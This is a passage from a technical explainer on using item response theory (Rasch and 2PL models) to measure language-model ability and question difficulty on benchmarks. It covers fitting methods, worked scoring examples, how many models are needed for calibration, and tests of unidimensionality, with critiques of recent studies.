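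Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch, 2PL and 3PL models to language models' answers on 22 datasets and found that the 2PL and 3PL models predicted held-out answers no better than the simpler Rasch model. They suspect that they had too few language models to estimate the extra parameters well, so the result doesn't show that the questions are equally discriminating.

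### The likelihood

If testers knew each model's success rate on each question, they could find differences in ability or difficulty by subtracting the logits of those rates. But they usually have only one answer from each model to each question, and a single right answer gives a success rate of 100%, whose logit is infinite. They therefore look for the abilities and difficulties that would make the full set of answers most probable.

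For any proposed set of values, the formula gives each cell a probability of a correct answer, P. A cell with a correct answer contributes P, and a cell with a wrong one contributes 1 - P. Multiplying the contributions gives the likelihood. In practice, programs add up logarithms instead, because a product of a million probabilities is too small for a computer to store:

log-likelihood = sum of [y × ln(P) + (1 - y) × ln(1 - P)]

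where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The sum runs only over the filled cells, so nobody has to invent answers for questions that a model never saw. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once we know a model's ability, its success on one question says nothing further about its success on another. Two questions about the same obscure river would probably break that assumption.

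### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The likelihood depends on abilities and difficulties only through the gaps between them, which leaves the scale partly undetermined. If we add 10 to the abilities of A and B and to the difficulties of both kinds of question, the abilities become 11 and 10 and the difficulties 9 and 12. Every gap stays the same, and therefore every probability, so both versions fit any data equally well.

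In the 2PL the unit is free as well. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give the full set of changes that leave every probability untouched. In the notation used here, for any number m and any positive number s, they are

theta* = (theta - m) / s

b* = (b - m) / s

a* = s × a

The analyst therefore has to choose an origin and a unit. A common choice sets the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Another sets the average difficulty to 0. The Rasch model needs only an origin, because fixing every discrimination at 1 already determines the unit. In the 2PL, reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring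 discriminations to be zero or more, so that higher ability never lowers the chance of success.

The meaning of a published ability depends on these choices. If a tester fits the Rasch model and sets the average ability to 0, an ability of 1 means one logit above the average of the models in that table. If the tester then adds twenty excellent models and fits the table again, every older model's ability estimate falls, though none of them has got worse. Two benchmarks fitted separately have different zeros, so an ability of 1 on one needn't match an ability of 1 on the other.

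Notation varies too. Takayama and Shimizu multiply the discrimination by 1.702, a traditional constant that makes the logistic curve closely follow the normal curve used in early item response theory. A discrimination of 1 in their paper therefore equals 1.702 in the formulas above. Qu and colleagues use b for a question's easiness rather than its difficulty.

### Fitting the table

The most direct method is to estimate abilities and question parameters together by alternating between them. Takayama and Shimizu start with rough values, hold the questions fixed and find the best ability for each language model. Then they hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each question. They convert the results back to the chosen origin and unit, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Their version also accepts the probability that a language model gives to the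 correct option, so a probability of 0.8 counts as eight tenths of a correct answer. They caution that the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

Joint fitting estimates each language model's ability while the question parameters are still uncertain, so errors in one set of estimates affect the other. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by estimating the question parameters first, without estimating individual abilities. It treats the abilities as draws from a distribution, usually normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which also fixes the scale. The usual algorithm is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

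In the expectation step, the program uses its current guesses about the questions to calculate how probable each possible ability is for each language model. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only possible abilities are -1, 0 and 1, with prior chances of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and that the current guess for every difficulty is 0. A model answers all three of its questions correctly. The chance of that is about 2 percent at ability -1, 12.5 percent at 0 and 39 percent at 1. Multiplying these by the prior chances and rescaling to a total of 100 percent gives 3, 38 and 59 percent. The program keeps all three abilities, weighted by these percentages, rather than picking one.

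In the maximisation step, the program updates its estimates for the questions. For the Rasch model, it adjusts each question's difficulty until the expected number of correct answers, summed over all these fractional models, equals the observed number. If fewer models answered a question correctly than expected, its estimated difficulty rises. The new difficulties change the plausible abilities, so the program repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

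A Bayesian fit puts a prior distribution on the difficulties and discriminations too. It produces a range of plausible values for every parameter in the model, usually as many random draws. Truong and colleagues note that this is useful but takes a lot of computation. A penalised fit takes less, because it finds a single best set of values while penalising extreme ones. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, penalises abilities and difficulties far from 0 and discriminations far from 1.

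Such penalties keep difficulty estimates finite. Without one, if no model answers a question correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty goes up, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Truong and colleagues remove questions on which every model got the same result. But questions that all but one of the models get right are nearly as troublesome, and language model benchmarks contain many of them.

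Software written for exams can fail on such data. Qu and colleagues tried to fit answers from 2,211 language models on six benchmarks, each with between 541 and 12,032 questions. The EM program mirt, a standard tool, failed to converge on the four largest. The Python program py-irt, which uses a faster approximation to a Bayesian fit, was much less accurate than the alternatives on simulated data. Their own method replaces the likelihood with a series of simpler least-squares problems, and it ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the next fastest method on the six benchmarks. A tester can now fit a 2PL to a large leaderboard, but should check that the program converged before trusting the output.

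### Scoring a new model by hand

Once a tester has estimated the questions' difficulties, they can score a new model without refitting the whole table. The simplest case needs no calculation. *Ability estimation with IRT* (Thompson, 2009) shows that someone who gets only one of two equally difficult questions right has an estimated ability equal to that difficulty.

Estimating ability takes a few steps when the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a new model, C, answers five questions with Rasch difficulties of -1, -1, 0, 1 and 2, and gets three right. The maximum likelihood estimate of C's ability is the value at which the expected number of correct answers is also three.

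Start with a guess of 0. The chances of success are 0.731, 0.731, 0.500, 0.269 and 0.119, which add up to 2.35. That is too low, so C's ability must be higher than 0. To decide how much higher, we need the information in each question, which for the Rasch model is p(1 - p), where p is the chance of success. At an ability of 0 the five questions have a total information of 0.945. The rule for the next guess, known as Newton's method, is

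new theta = old theta + (number right - expected number right) / information

This gives 0 + (3 - 2.35)/0.945 = 0.69. Another round gives 0.70, and after that the estimate hardly moves.

| Difficulty | C's answer | Chance of success at 0.70 | Information, p(1 - p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | right | 0.846 | 0.131 |
| -1 | right | 0.846 | 0.131 |
| 0 | wrong | 0.668 | 0.222 |
| 1 | right | 0.426 | 0.244 |
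| 2 | wrong | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Total | 3 right | 3.000 | 0.896 |

The standard error is one divided by the square root of the information:

SE = 1 / √0.896 = 1.06

A 95 percent interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from -1.4 to 2.8. That means an error rate between 6 and 80 percent on questions of difficulty 0, so five questions provide almost no information about C.

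The interval is also rough because it assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. In the simulations in *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), some kinds of ability estimate were far from normal on short tests and approached normality only on longer ones. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the information rises to 17.9 and the standard error falls to 0.24. This calculation still treats the difficulties as exact, although estimates based on a few dozen models contain error.

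A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of getting it right. In the Rasch model this maximum is 0.25, so a test made entirely of such questions needs 100 of them for a standard error of 0.2, and 400 for 0.1. A question that the model gets right 95 percent of the time provides 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum. This is why saturated questions add so little and adaptive tests choose questions whose difficulty is near the model's estimated ability. In the 2PL the information is a² × p(1 - p), so a question with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much as a Rasch question with the same chance of success.

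Which questions C got right made no difference to its estimate. If it had missed an easy question and answered the hardest one correctly, it would still have three right and an estimated ability of 0.70. In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers on a given set of questions contains all the information in the answers about ability. The 2PL instead weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, so two language models with equal scores on the same test can have different estimated abilities.

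Maximum likelihood gives an infinite ability estimate when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, describes two alternatives that add a prior distribution of abilities. One takes the most probable ability given the answers and the prior, and the other takes the average of all possible abilities, weighted by their probability given the same information. With a standard normal prior, C's most probable ability is only about a third of a logit, less than half of the maximum likelihood estimate. The prior affects estimates most for models with few answers, so anyone comparing a thoroughly tested model with a barely tested one needs to know which method produced the estimates.

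### Easy subsets and hard subsets

This arithmetic works if the answers follow the equation. Truong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the separation holds for real language models. They collected answers from 172 language models to 217,268 questions in 22 datasets from HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results. Each dataset had answers from 32 to 135 models. Some datasets, such as WikiFact, test factual knowledge, but others cover mathematics, sentiment in film reviews or the refusal of harmful requests.

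For each dataset, the researchers held out one language model and estimated the question difficulties from the others. They then drew 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each. On every subset, they calculated the held-out model's Rasch ability, with the difficulties fixed, and its plain accuracy, converted to logits so that the two scores would be comparable.

The accuracy scores fell into two clusters, one for the easy subsets and one for the hard subsets, and neither included the model's result on the full dataset. The distribution of Rasch abilities did include it. Similarly, Model A's accuracy in logits would be about 2 on easy subsets and about -1 on hard ones, while its estimated ability would stay near 1 on both.

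Plain accuracy was bound to fail here, because easy questions raise any model's accuracy. The Rasch abilities did not split in the same way, which is the more useful result. If question difficulty varied widely from one language model to another, difficulties estimated from the other models would not have corrected the score of the model left out. However, Truong and colleagues call a method reliable if its spread of estimates includes the full-data value, a lenient standard that a very imprecise method could meet. Their plots cover commonsense questions, text classification and safety, so they don't establish how well the method separates ability from difficulty for facts recalled from memory.

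Another experiment in the same paper produced more striking numbers but is weaker evidence. Truong and colleagues drew two separate random sets of 50 questions, scored a language model on one set, and used the score to predict which questions in the other it would get right. The average AUC was 0.78 for the Rasch predictions and 0.50 for the accuracy predictions, which the researchers describe as equivalent to random guessing.

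However, the accuracy method's AUC is 0.5 by construction. If a model got 60 percent of the first set right, the method predicted a 60 percent chance of success on every question in the second. Because these predictions are identical, every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie. Even the model's true ability would give an AUC of 0.5 if used without question difficulties.

The AUC of 0.78 is not evidence about the ability estimates either. For a single language model, Rasch predictions rank questions only by difficulty. Raising the estimated ability raises all the predictions without changing their order, so even a very wrong estimate would give the same AUC. The experiment shows that questions which are hard for other language models also tend to be hard for a new one. This supports item response theory and fits another finding in the paper, that much of the power to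 predict individual answers comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than the ability of the models, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unreliable.

This experiment drew both question sets at random from the same pool, so accuracy on one should predict accuracy on the other reasonably well. A fairer test would compare predicted and actual error rates on a second set that is easier or harder than the first. If model A gets 27 percent of hard questions right, a forecast based on accuracy alone is 27 percent on easy questions too, while a Rasch fit predicts 88 percent.

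### Uneven testing in simulation

On real leaderboards, questions differ in difficulty and some models haven't answered all of them. The missing answers often follow a pattern, as when developers add problems that older models never attempt. Kang simulated the consequences. The true ranking is known in a simulation, so we can tell which method gets closer to it.

Kang simulated four evaluations, covering language models, clinical drug trials, self-driving cars and security software. In the language model case, every system took every task, and both averaging and a 2PL fit recovered the true ranking perfectly. In the others, only 60 to 67 percent of the system-condition pairs had data, and some weak systems faced only easy conditions while some strong ones faced mostly hard conditions. The rank correlation between average scores and true abilities fell to 0.92 for drugs and cars and to 0.81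 for security software, while the correlation for the 2PL estimates stayed at 0.996 or above.

Kang then varied the share of missing cells from 0 to 70 percent and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5, using ten systems and ten items. When the missing cells depended on difficulty, the average score's correlation with the true ranking fell as low as 0.24, while the 2PL fit's correlation averaged at least 0.993 in every combination. When cells were missing at random, the average score's correlation never fell below 0.77.

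Kang generated the data from the 2PL, which gives the 2PL an advantage in these results, and acknowledges that the design favours methods that model difficulty. The cells were also unusually informative, with between 100 and 1,000 trials each, whereas a language model benchmark often has one. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well a 2PL would do on a real leaderboard. It does show convincingly that averages can be badly wrong when stronger systems take harder tests, and that random gaps are much less harmful. It also confirms that a fit can still work with missing cells if the systems overlap enough. Kang required at least two items per system and three systems per item.

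### Accuracy or ability

One could object that there is no need to estimate ability and difficulty, because a model's accuracy on a well-defined set of questions is already a valid measurement. Accuracy is the share of those questions the model answers correctly, and nobody has to believe in a hidden trait to understand it. The objection is a serious one for factual reliability, since a user who asks about rivers wants to know how often the answer will be wrong, not where the model falls on a logit scale.

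Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that choosing between classical test theory and item response theory means choosing between theories of capability. Classical test theory defines capability as average performance on a set of items, while item response theory defines it as a latent ability that produces the answers. The resulting scores measure different things, and testers can't tell from the data alone which they should care about.

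In experiments with seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks, the two approaches mostly ranked the models in the same order but sometimes rated a result differently. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm-detection task, but its estimated ability was higher on the word-category task because those questions were harder.

Claims about ability need more justification than claims about difficulty. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that inferring a hidden capability from test scores requires a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, along with data that represent it properly. Such theories are underdeveloped for language models. Truong and colleagues suggest that ability may reflect how closely a model matches the text of the internet, and difficulty how much a question differs from the model's training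 text, but they leave this hypothesis for others to test. Takayama and Shimizu are more cautious and define ability only as performance within a particular benchmark and testing procedure.

Jo and Wilson reply that accuracy involves assumptions too. A benchmark asks each question in one wording, but people usually take its accuracy to apply to other wordings as well. When Jo and Wilson compared the original wording with many rephrasings, accuracy differed systematically in 38 of 56 combinations of model and task, by up to about 15 percentage points. An ability estimated from a single wording has the same bias, so this result doesn't favour item response theory.

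Truong and colleagues give a more practical reply. They accept that comparing average scores is valid when every model takes the same questions, but object that this is often impossible. For example, hospitals can't share private patient data, so models tested at different hospitals face different questions. The history of factual benchmarks supports this objection, since it includes revised question sets, retired questions and private tests.

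When every model has answered every question on a fixed test, Rasch ability is accuracy on a nonlinear scale, so the two rank the models identically. A 2PL can change the order, but only by giving some questions more weight than others. Ability becomes useful when models have answered different questions, or when someone wants to estimate the error rate on an untested mix of questions.

Testers who prefer error rates can still calculate them. The formula uses a model's ability and a question's difficulty to give the model's chance of answering correctly. Averaging these chances over any set of questions with known difficulties predicts the model's accuracy on that set, and anyone can check the prediction by asking the model those questions.

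## How many models are needed to calibrate a question

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that language model benchmarks usually have thousands of questions but only tens or hundreds of models. A school exam, by contrast, may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. Their own study is large for the field, with up to 192 models and 5,255 questions. At the extreme, Zhou, Huang and colleagues used 12 models and 41,871 questions in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025). They estimated four numbers for each question (discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling) from only twelve right-or-wrong answers.

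Thousands of questions are plenty for estimating a model's ability, but each model provides only one answer for estimating a question's difficulty.

### The error in a difficulty estimate

Suppose that N models all have the same known ability and each has a chance p of answering a question correctly. The standard error of the question's Rasch difficulty is then about

SE = 1 / √(N × p × (1 - p))

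This is the formula for the error in an ability, except that the information now adds up over models instead of questions.

| Number of models | 50% chance of success | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Estimating a question's difficulty with a standard error of 0.2 logits takes 100 models if half of them answer correctly, 278 if a tenth do, and 1,276 if one in fifty does. Questions about rare facts, which most models get wrong, therefore need the most models to calibrate.

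An error of 0.71 logits is large. The 95 percent interval extends 1.4 logits either side of the estimate, so a model with a predicted 50 percent chance of success could have a true chance anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. The figure of 1.30 for 30 models understates the error. If each model has a 2 percent chance of answering correctly, all 30 will miss the question 55 percent of the time, and the maximum likelihood estimate of its difficulty is then infinite. With 100 models, this still happens 13 percent of the time.

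Adding weak models to the panel hardly helps calibrate hard questions. On a question of difficulty 4, a model of ability 0 succeeds 1.8 percent of the time and provides 0.018 units of information. A model of ability 3 succeeds 27 percent of the time and provides 0.197 units, about as much as eleven of the weaker models. A public leaderboard with hundreds of small open models may therefore have few that help calibrate hard factual questions.

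Errors in individual difficulties matter less when a tester averages over many questions. If 30 models calibrate each of 50 middling questions, the standard error of the average difficulty is 0.37/√50, or about 0.05 logits. A new model's ability estimate from 50 questions would have a standard error of about 0.3 logits even if their difficulties were known exactly. Thirty models may therefore be enough to put two broad sets of middling questions on one scale, but they are far too few to establish how hard any single question is.

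Averaging over questions works only if the errors in their estimated difficulty are unrelated. If the panel of models is better at chemistry than its general ability would predict, all the chemistry questions will look too easy, and averaging over them won't remove the error.

### What simulations show

In practice, testers also have to estimate the abilities, which adds error. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated answers in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took question parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so the simulated data resemble real leaderboards more closely than data drawn from textbook distributions. They generated tables of answers under three common IRT models and 18,000 conditions in total.

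They compared marginal maximum likelihood with three other ways of fitting the tables. Markov chain Monte Carlo does a full Bayesian fit by random sampling. Variational inference, which py-irt uses, is a faster approximation. The neural method from *Lost in Benchmarks?* trains one network to estimate abilities and another to estimate question parameters.

No method was reliable in every setting. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that scaled to large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few language models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Qu and colleagues had similar problems with the programs mirt and py-irt. The unreliable rankings are more worrying than the unreliable parameters, because a tester might assume that the models would be ranked correctly even if the difficulty estimates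 were noisy.

Clustered abilities are a likely problem for language models, since a panel may combine many small open models with a few of the strongest commercial ones. Suppose 50 models have an ability of -2 and another 50 have an ability of 2. Half of them will answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly, but the standard error of its difficulty is 0.31 instead of 0.20, because most of the answers are predictable. The panel also gives only two distinct success rates for each question, which are enough to determine its difficulty and discrimination but not its floor as well, however many models each cluster has.

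Takayama and Shimizu measured how quickly the error shrinks as the panel grows by simulating between 25 and 1,000 language models, with normally distributed abilities, answering 100 questions under a 2PL. From 100 models upward, the typical standard errors of difficulty and discrimination were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. The error in the abilities fell in the same way with the number of questions. True difficulties ran only from -2 to 2, so the simulation leaves out the very hard questions that cause the most trouble.

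Takayama and Shimizu also tested whether fewer models are enough if the tester records the probability each model gives to the correct option. They started with 100 models that had only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the question parameters slightly more than adding 100 models without them.

The benefit depends heavily on how noisy the reported probabilities are. In these simulations, a reported probability around 0.5 had about a twentieth of the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. When the researchers started with 100 models that had probabilities and added some with only right-or-wrong answers, the estimates of the question parameters at first became less accurate, because the method gave the noisier answers the same weight as the probabilities.

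The method has limited use for factual questions. Output probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and models that reason before answering have no simple probability for an answer. An open question such as "When was this church built?" also has no fixed options, so the chance of a correct answer is spread over every acceptable wording. A tester could estimate that chance by asking the model the same question many times.

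### Repeated runs of one model

Asking one model the same question ten times gives ten answers, but it does not turn one model into ten. To see what the repeats add, suppose again that all N models have the same ability and that each answers R times. The variance of the overall share of correct answers is

variance = (B + W/R) / N

where W is the average variation between runs of the same model, and B is the variation between models in their chance of success. The two add up to p(1 - p). Repeats reduce W/R, but they leave B untouched.

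If every model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly on every run, the between-model variance B is zero, and 30 models with ten runs each give as precise an estimate as 300 models with one run each. If half the models always answer correctly and half never do, the within-model variance W is zero, and repeated runs add no information. Facts recalled from memory are probably closer to this second case, since a model that has learned a fact well tends to give it every time, and two models of equal ability may have learned different facts. With B at 0.20 and W at 0.05, increasing the runs per model from one to ten reduces the error in a difficulty estimate from 30 models only from 0.37 to 0.33 logits.

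The same limit applies to reported probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu simulated models whose chance of success on a given question depended only on their ability, so B was zero. Their figures for the value of reported probabilities are therefore a best case. They also caution that repeated queries reduce noise without adding independent respondents.

### Related models

Different models may also not be independent respondents. Developers train them on much of the same web text. Many open models are fine-tuned from the same base model and have nearly the same factual knowledge. Others are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation, and can reproduce its mistakes. If a rare fact was missing from a base model's training data, twenty versions of that model may all miss a question about it, and a standard IRT fit will treat those errors as twenty independent pieces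 of evidence that the question is hard.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a panel consists of equal groups of m related models, and r is the correlation between the answers of two models in the same group after allowing for ability, the panel is worth about

effective N = N / (1 + (m - 1) × r)

independent models.

Paquin and Jain (2026) show in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* how redundant the models on a leaderboard can be. They calibrated the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, on 1,000 open models. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and the 1,000 came from 50 combinations of base family and size, about 20 models each. If models from the same combination had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 would be equivalent to about 149 independent models, and the true standard errors would be 2.6 times the reported ones. With a correlation of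 1, they would be equivalent to 50.

Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for the question parameters, given so many models, but not for statistics that count models, so they report those statistics again with duplicates removed. They also split the 1,000 models randomly into two halves and calibrated the questions on each half. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992.

This is good evidence that the difficulties would hold for similar models, but it probably makes them look more certain than they are. A random split puts fine-tuned versions of the same base model in both halves, so some of the agreement comes from shared training. A stricter test would keep each model family in one half. Even if we accept the figure, the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with sample size, implies correlations of roughly 0.96 between two panels of 100 models,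 0.88 between panels of 30 and 0.75 between panels of 12.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for small panels. The researchers calibrated questions, including some from mathematics competitions, on 12 models. They then left out each model in turn and re-estimated the difficulties from the other 11. The new difficulties always correlated with the original ones at 0.91 or more, which the researchers take as support for using 12 models.

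However, this test is too easy to pass. If 12 models answered every question by tossing a coin, no question would be harder than any other. The number of correct answers among all 12 would still correlate with the number among any 11 of them at √(11/12), or about 0.96, because the two counts share 11 models. The test shows that no single model dominates the results, but not that a different set of 12 would give similar difficulties.

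A tester can deal with related models by keeping one from each combination of family and size. If that left 50 roughly independent models, the standard error for a question that half of them answer correctly would be 0.28 logits. Alternatively, the tester can keep every model and calculate the intervals by resampling whole families and refitting each time. This uses all the answers without assuming they are independent. Neither approach accounts for similarities between families, such as those from training on the same web pages.

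### Choosing between Rasch and richer models

A small panel also limits how complex the IRT model can be. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used 15 language models, far fewer than the 200 respondents it cites as the classical recommendation for a stable 2PL. A model with only difficulty parameters converged, but the 2PL did not, even with a penalty on extreme discriminations. Its estimates ranged from -15.9 to 11.1 for ability and from -31.9 to 25.2 for difficulty. These values are implausibly extreme on a logit scale, where a gap of ten logits already means odds of about 22,000 to 1.

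One cause of such failures is a question that divides the panel perfectly. If the five best models answer it correctly and the rest get it wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Perfect divisions are much more common with 15 models than with 500.

The evidence on somewhat larger panels is mixed. Truong and colleagues, whose datasets each had between 32 and 135 language models, found that the 2PL and 3PL predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with up to 192 language models, found that on each of eight safety benchmarks, including the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, discriminations varied by about a factor of ten and a statistical test rejected the assumption that they were all equal. Adding a floor or a ceiling brought almost no benefit.

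These results are compatible if, as Truong and colleagues suspected, their panels were too small to estimate the extra parameters well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide direct evidence that such estimates can be poor. They split their language models in half, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those questions kept on average only 28 percent of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38 percent on another, because many of them had received high estimates by chance.

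The Rasch model avoids this problem but introduces other errors. For example, a model of ability 2 correctly answers a question with a difficulty of 0 and a true discrimination of 0.5 73 percent of the time, while the Rasch model with the same difficulty predicts 88 percent. Such errors partly cancel over many questions, so the Rasch model is a sensible default for panels of a few dozen models. With a hundred or more reasonably independent models, a 2PL is worth using if it predicts held-out answers better. A 3PL that estimates a separate floor for each question is rarely justified at these panel sizes.

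### Priors and honest intervals

A middle course is to fit a 2PL with priors on the question parameters, which takes little effort. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, the 25 sharpest questions kept 68 and 76 percent of their discrimination in the other half, instead of 28 and 38 percent.

With few models, the estimated difficulty of a question depends heavily on the prior. Suppose 12 models of ability 0 attempt a question and one gets it right. The maximum likelihood estimate of its Rasch difficulty is 2.4. With a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable difficulty is 2.0 if the prior has a standard deviation of 2, and 1.4 if it has a standard deviation of 1. The predicted chance of success for a new model of ability 2 is 40 percent with the maximum likelihood estimate, 51 percent with the wider prior and 65 percent with the tighter one. If 10 of 120 models had answered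 correctly, the same share, even the tighter prior would lower the difficulty only from 2.4 to 2.2. Testers with small panels should therefore try more than one prior and report how much the predictions change.

Testers should also include the uncertainty about the questions in the intervals they publish for models. They often leave it out, as in the earlier calculation for model C. In an analysis of real MMLU answers, Takayama and Shimizu found that the typical standard error of the ability estimates for 22 models was 0.175 with the question parameters fixed and 0.239 with their uncertainty included. Ignoring that uncertainty would have made the intervals about a quarter too narrow.

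Intervals can also be too wide. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added intervals to the neural method, using 12 language models and 29,309 questions from *Lost in Benchmarks?*. The intervals clearly separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models by ability. This is hard to believe, because sampling error in a model's accuracy over that many questions is at most about 0.3 percentage points, and the estimated abilities ranged from -7.4 to 6.8.

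Mandujano Reyes checked the method's predictions against held-out answers. The predicted success rates were off by 18 to 26 percentage points on average when the calculation allowed for uncertainty in both discrimination and difficulty, and by about 8 points when it held discrimination fixed. Even when predictions are accurate on average, the intervals may be too wide or too narrow. A tester can check their width by calibrating the questions on separate groups of unrelated models and seeing whether the estimates differ by about as much as the intervals imply.

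## When one ability number is not enough, and when the answer key is wrong

Calibrating questions on more models makes the estimates more precise but does not correct a wrong formula. The Rasch model and its extensions describe each language model with a single ability number. This rests on three assumptions, and real answers violate all of them to some extent, though some apparent violations come from mistakes in the answer key.

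### Three assumptions behind a single ability

Unidimensionality means that one number per model is enough to predict its answers, apart from chance. If factual knowledge were unidimensional, a model that knows more about rivers would also know more about medicine and case law. This is plausible as a rough rule, since models that learn more from their training text tend to learn more about everything. But developers choose different training data, and a model trained on many medical journals may know more medicine than its general ability suggests.

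Monotonicity means that a more able model has a better chance of answering each question correctly. It fails when the same factor that makes a model more able also makes a particular mistake more likely. For example, a model that retains more text from the web may also retain more of the myths in that text.

The likelihood calculation assumed local independence, which means that a model's answers are unrelated once its ability is known. This assumption is doubtful for facts, because they come in clusters. If the training set contained a page about an obscure river, the model may know the river's length, source and tributaries. If not, it may know none of them. The formula for related models also works for related questions. Suppose a test asks ten questions about each river, and answers about the same river have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability. Those ten questions give only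 as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones, so the true standard error of a model's ability is almost twice the reported one.

A missing dimension also breaks local independence. If medical knowledge is a separate ability, a model that does better than expected on one medical question will probably do better than expected on others.

People who report only average scores often make the same assumptions without noticing. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that if answers are locally independent and the number of right answers contains all the information about ability, the Rasch model must hold. They also show that no two questions should then be negatively correlated across models, which testers can check. For example, suppose half the models in a panel have an ability of -1 and half an ability of 1,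 and two questions both have a difficulty of 0. The chance of getting both right is 7 percent for the weaker half and 53 percent for the stronger half. That averages 30 percent across the panel, compared with 25 percent if the two results were unrelated. If models that get one question right instead tend to get the other wrong, more than chance would explain, at least one assumption has failed.

### Evidence for several abilities

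Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) argue in *JE-IRT* that no single ranking of language models can hold for every question. They fitted a 2PL to the answers of 112 models on ten benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and allowed discrimination to be negative. Many of the 3,000 questions had a discrimination near or below zero, so stronger models did about as well on them as weaker ones, or worse. When they compared pairs of models on the mathematics tests, the stronger model often missed questions that the weaker one answered correctly.

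The comparison of pairs proves less than Yao and colleagues claim, because IRT predicts only the probability of a correct answer. Models A and B from the earlier examples follow the Rasch model exactly and are one logit apart, but on a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, A would still miss about 20 percent of the questions that B gets right.

The 2PL fit also looks doubtful. It predicted near-unanimous results on 42.5 percent of the questions, but the models were unanimous on only 2.7 percent. When a 2PL fit has converged, the expected number of right answers to each question equals the observed number. If the predicted chances were close to 0 or 1 on so many questions, the fit had probably not converged, and some of the negative discriminations may be artefacts.

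Yao and colleagues make a better argument for several abilities by using their multidimensional model, which takes a question's text as input, to pick a language model for each question. The chosen models answered 65 percent of questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for the single model with the best average. If one ability were enough, the same model would be the best choice for every question, and picking could not help. But the benchmarks range from arithmetic to medicine, so the gain doesn't show that factual knowledge itself has several dimensions.

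Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, ran a more careful test on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions fall into eight subject areas. They gave 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to a panel of language models, kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers, and removed 85 questions that none of them got right. They then fitted a 2PL to the remaining 428. The rank correlation between estimated ability and accuracy was 0.857. A Rasch fit would have given exactly 1, so the difference comes from unequal discriminations, which can't be estimated well from only 29 models. Between 14 and 26 percent of the discriminations exceeded 5, depending on the program's starting values, and the researchers had to cap them.

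Sharma and colleagues calculated four statistics to test whether models have separate abilities in different subjects. They also simulated hundreds of datasets of the same size in which every model had only one ability, because a small panel can produce apparent subject differences by chance.

| Statistic | Real data | Average with one ability | Simulations at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
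| Share of the main variation among questions that subject labels explain | 3.5% | 3.1% | 25% |
| Extra similarity between questions on the same subject (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 35% |
| Lowest correlation between ability in one subject and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Median rank correlation between accuracy in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.6% |

The first three results match what a single ability would produce, but the last does not, and it is unlikely to be due to chance even after allowing for four attempts. Model rankings change between subjects more than a single ability would predict, although the questions do not form clear groups by subject.

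In the simulations, the most sensitive statistic detected separate subject abilities 79 percent of the time when their correlation was 0.8, but only about a third of the time when it was 0.9. Sharma and colleagues reasonably conclude that one general ability dominates and that small differences between subjects remain possible. But their questions require a lot of reasoning, so the result may not apply to short factual questions.

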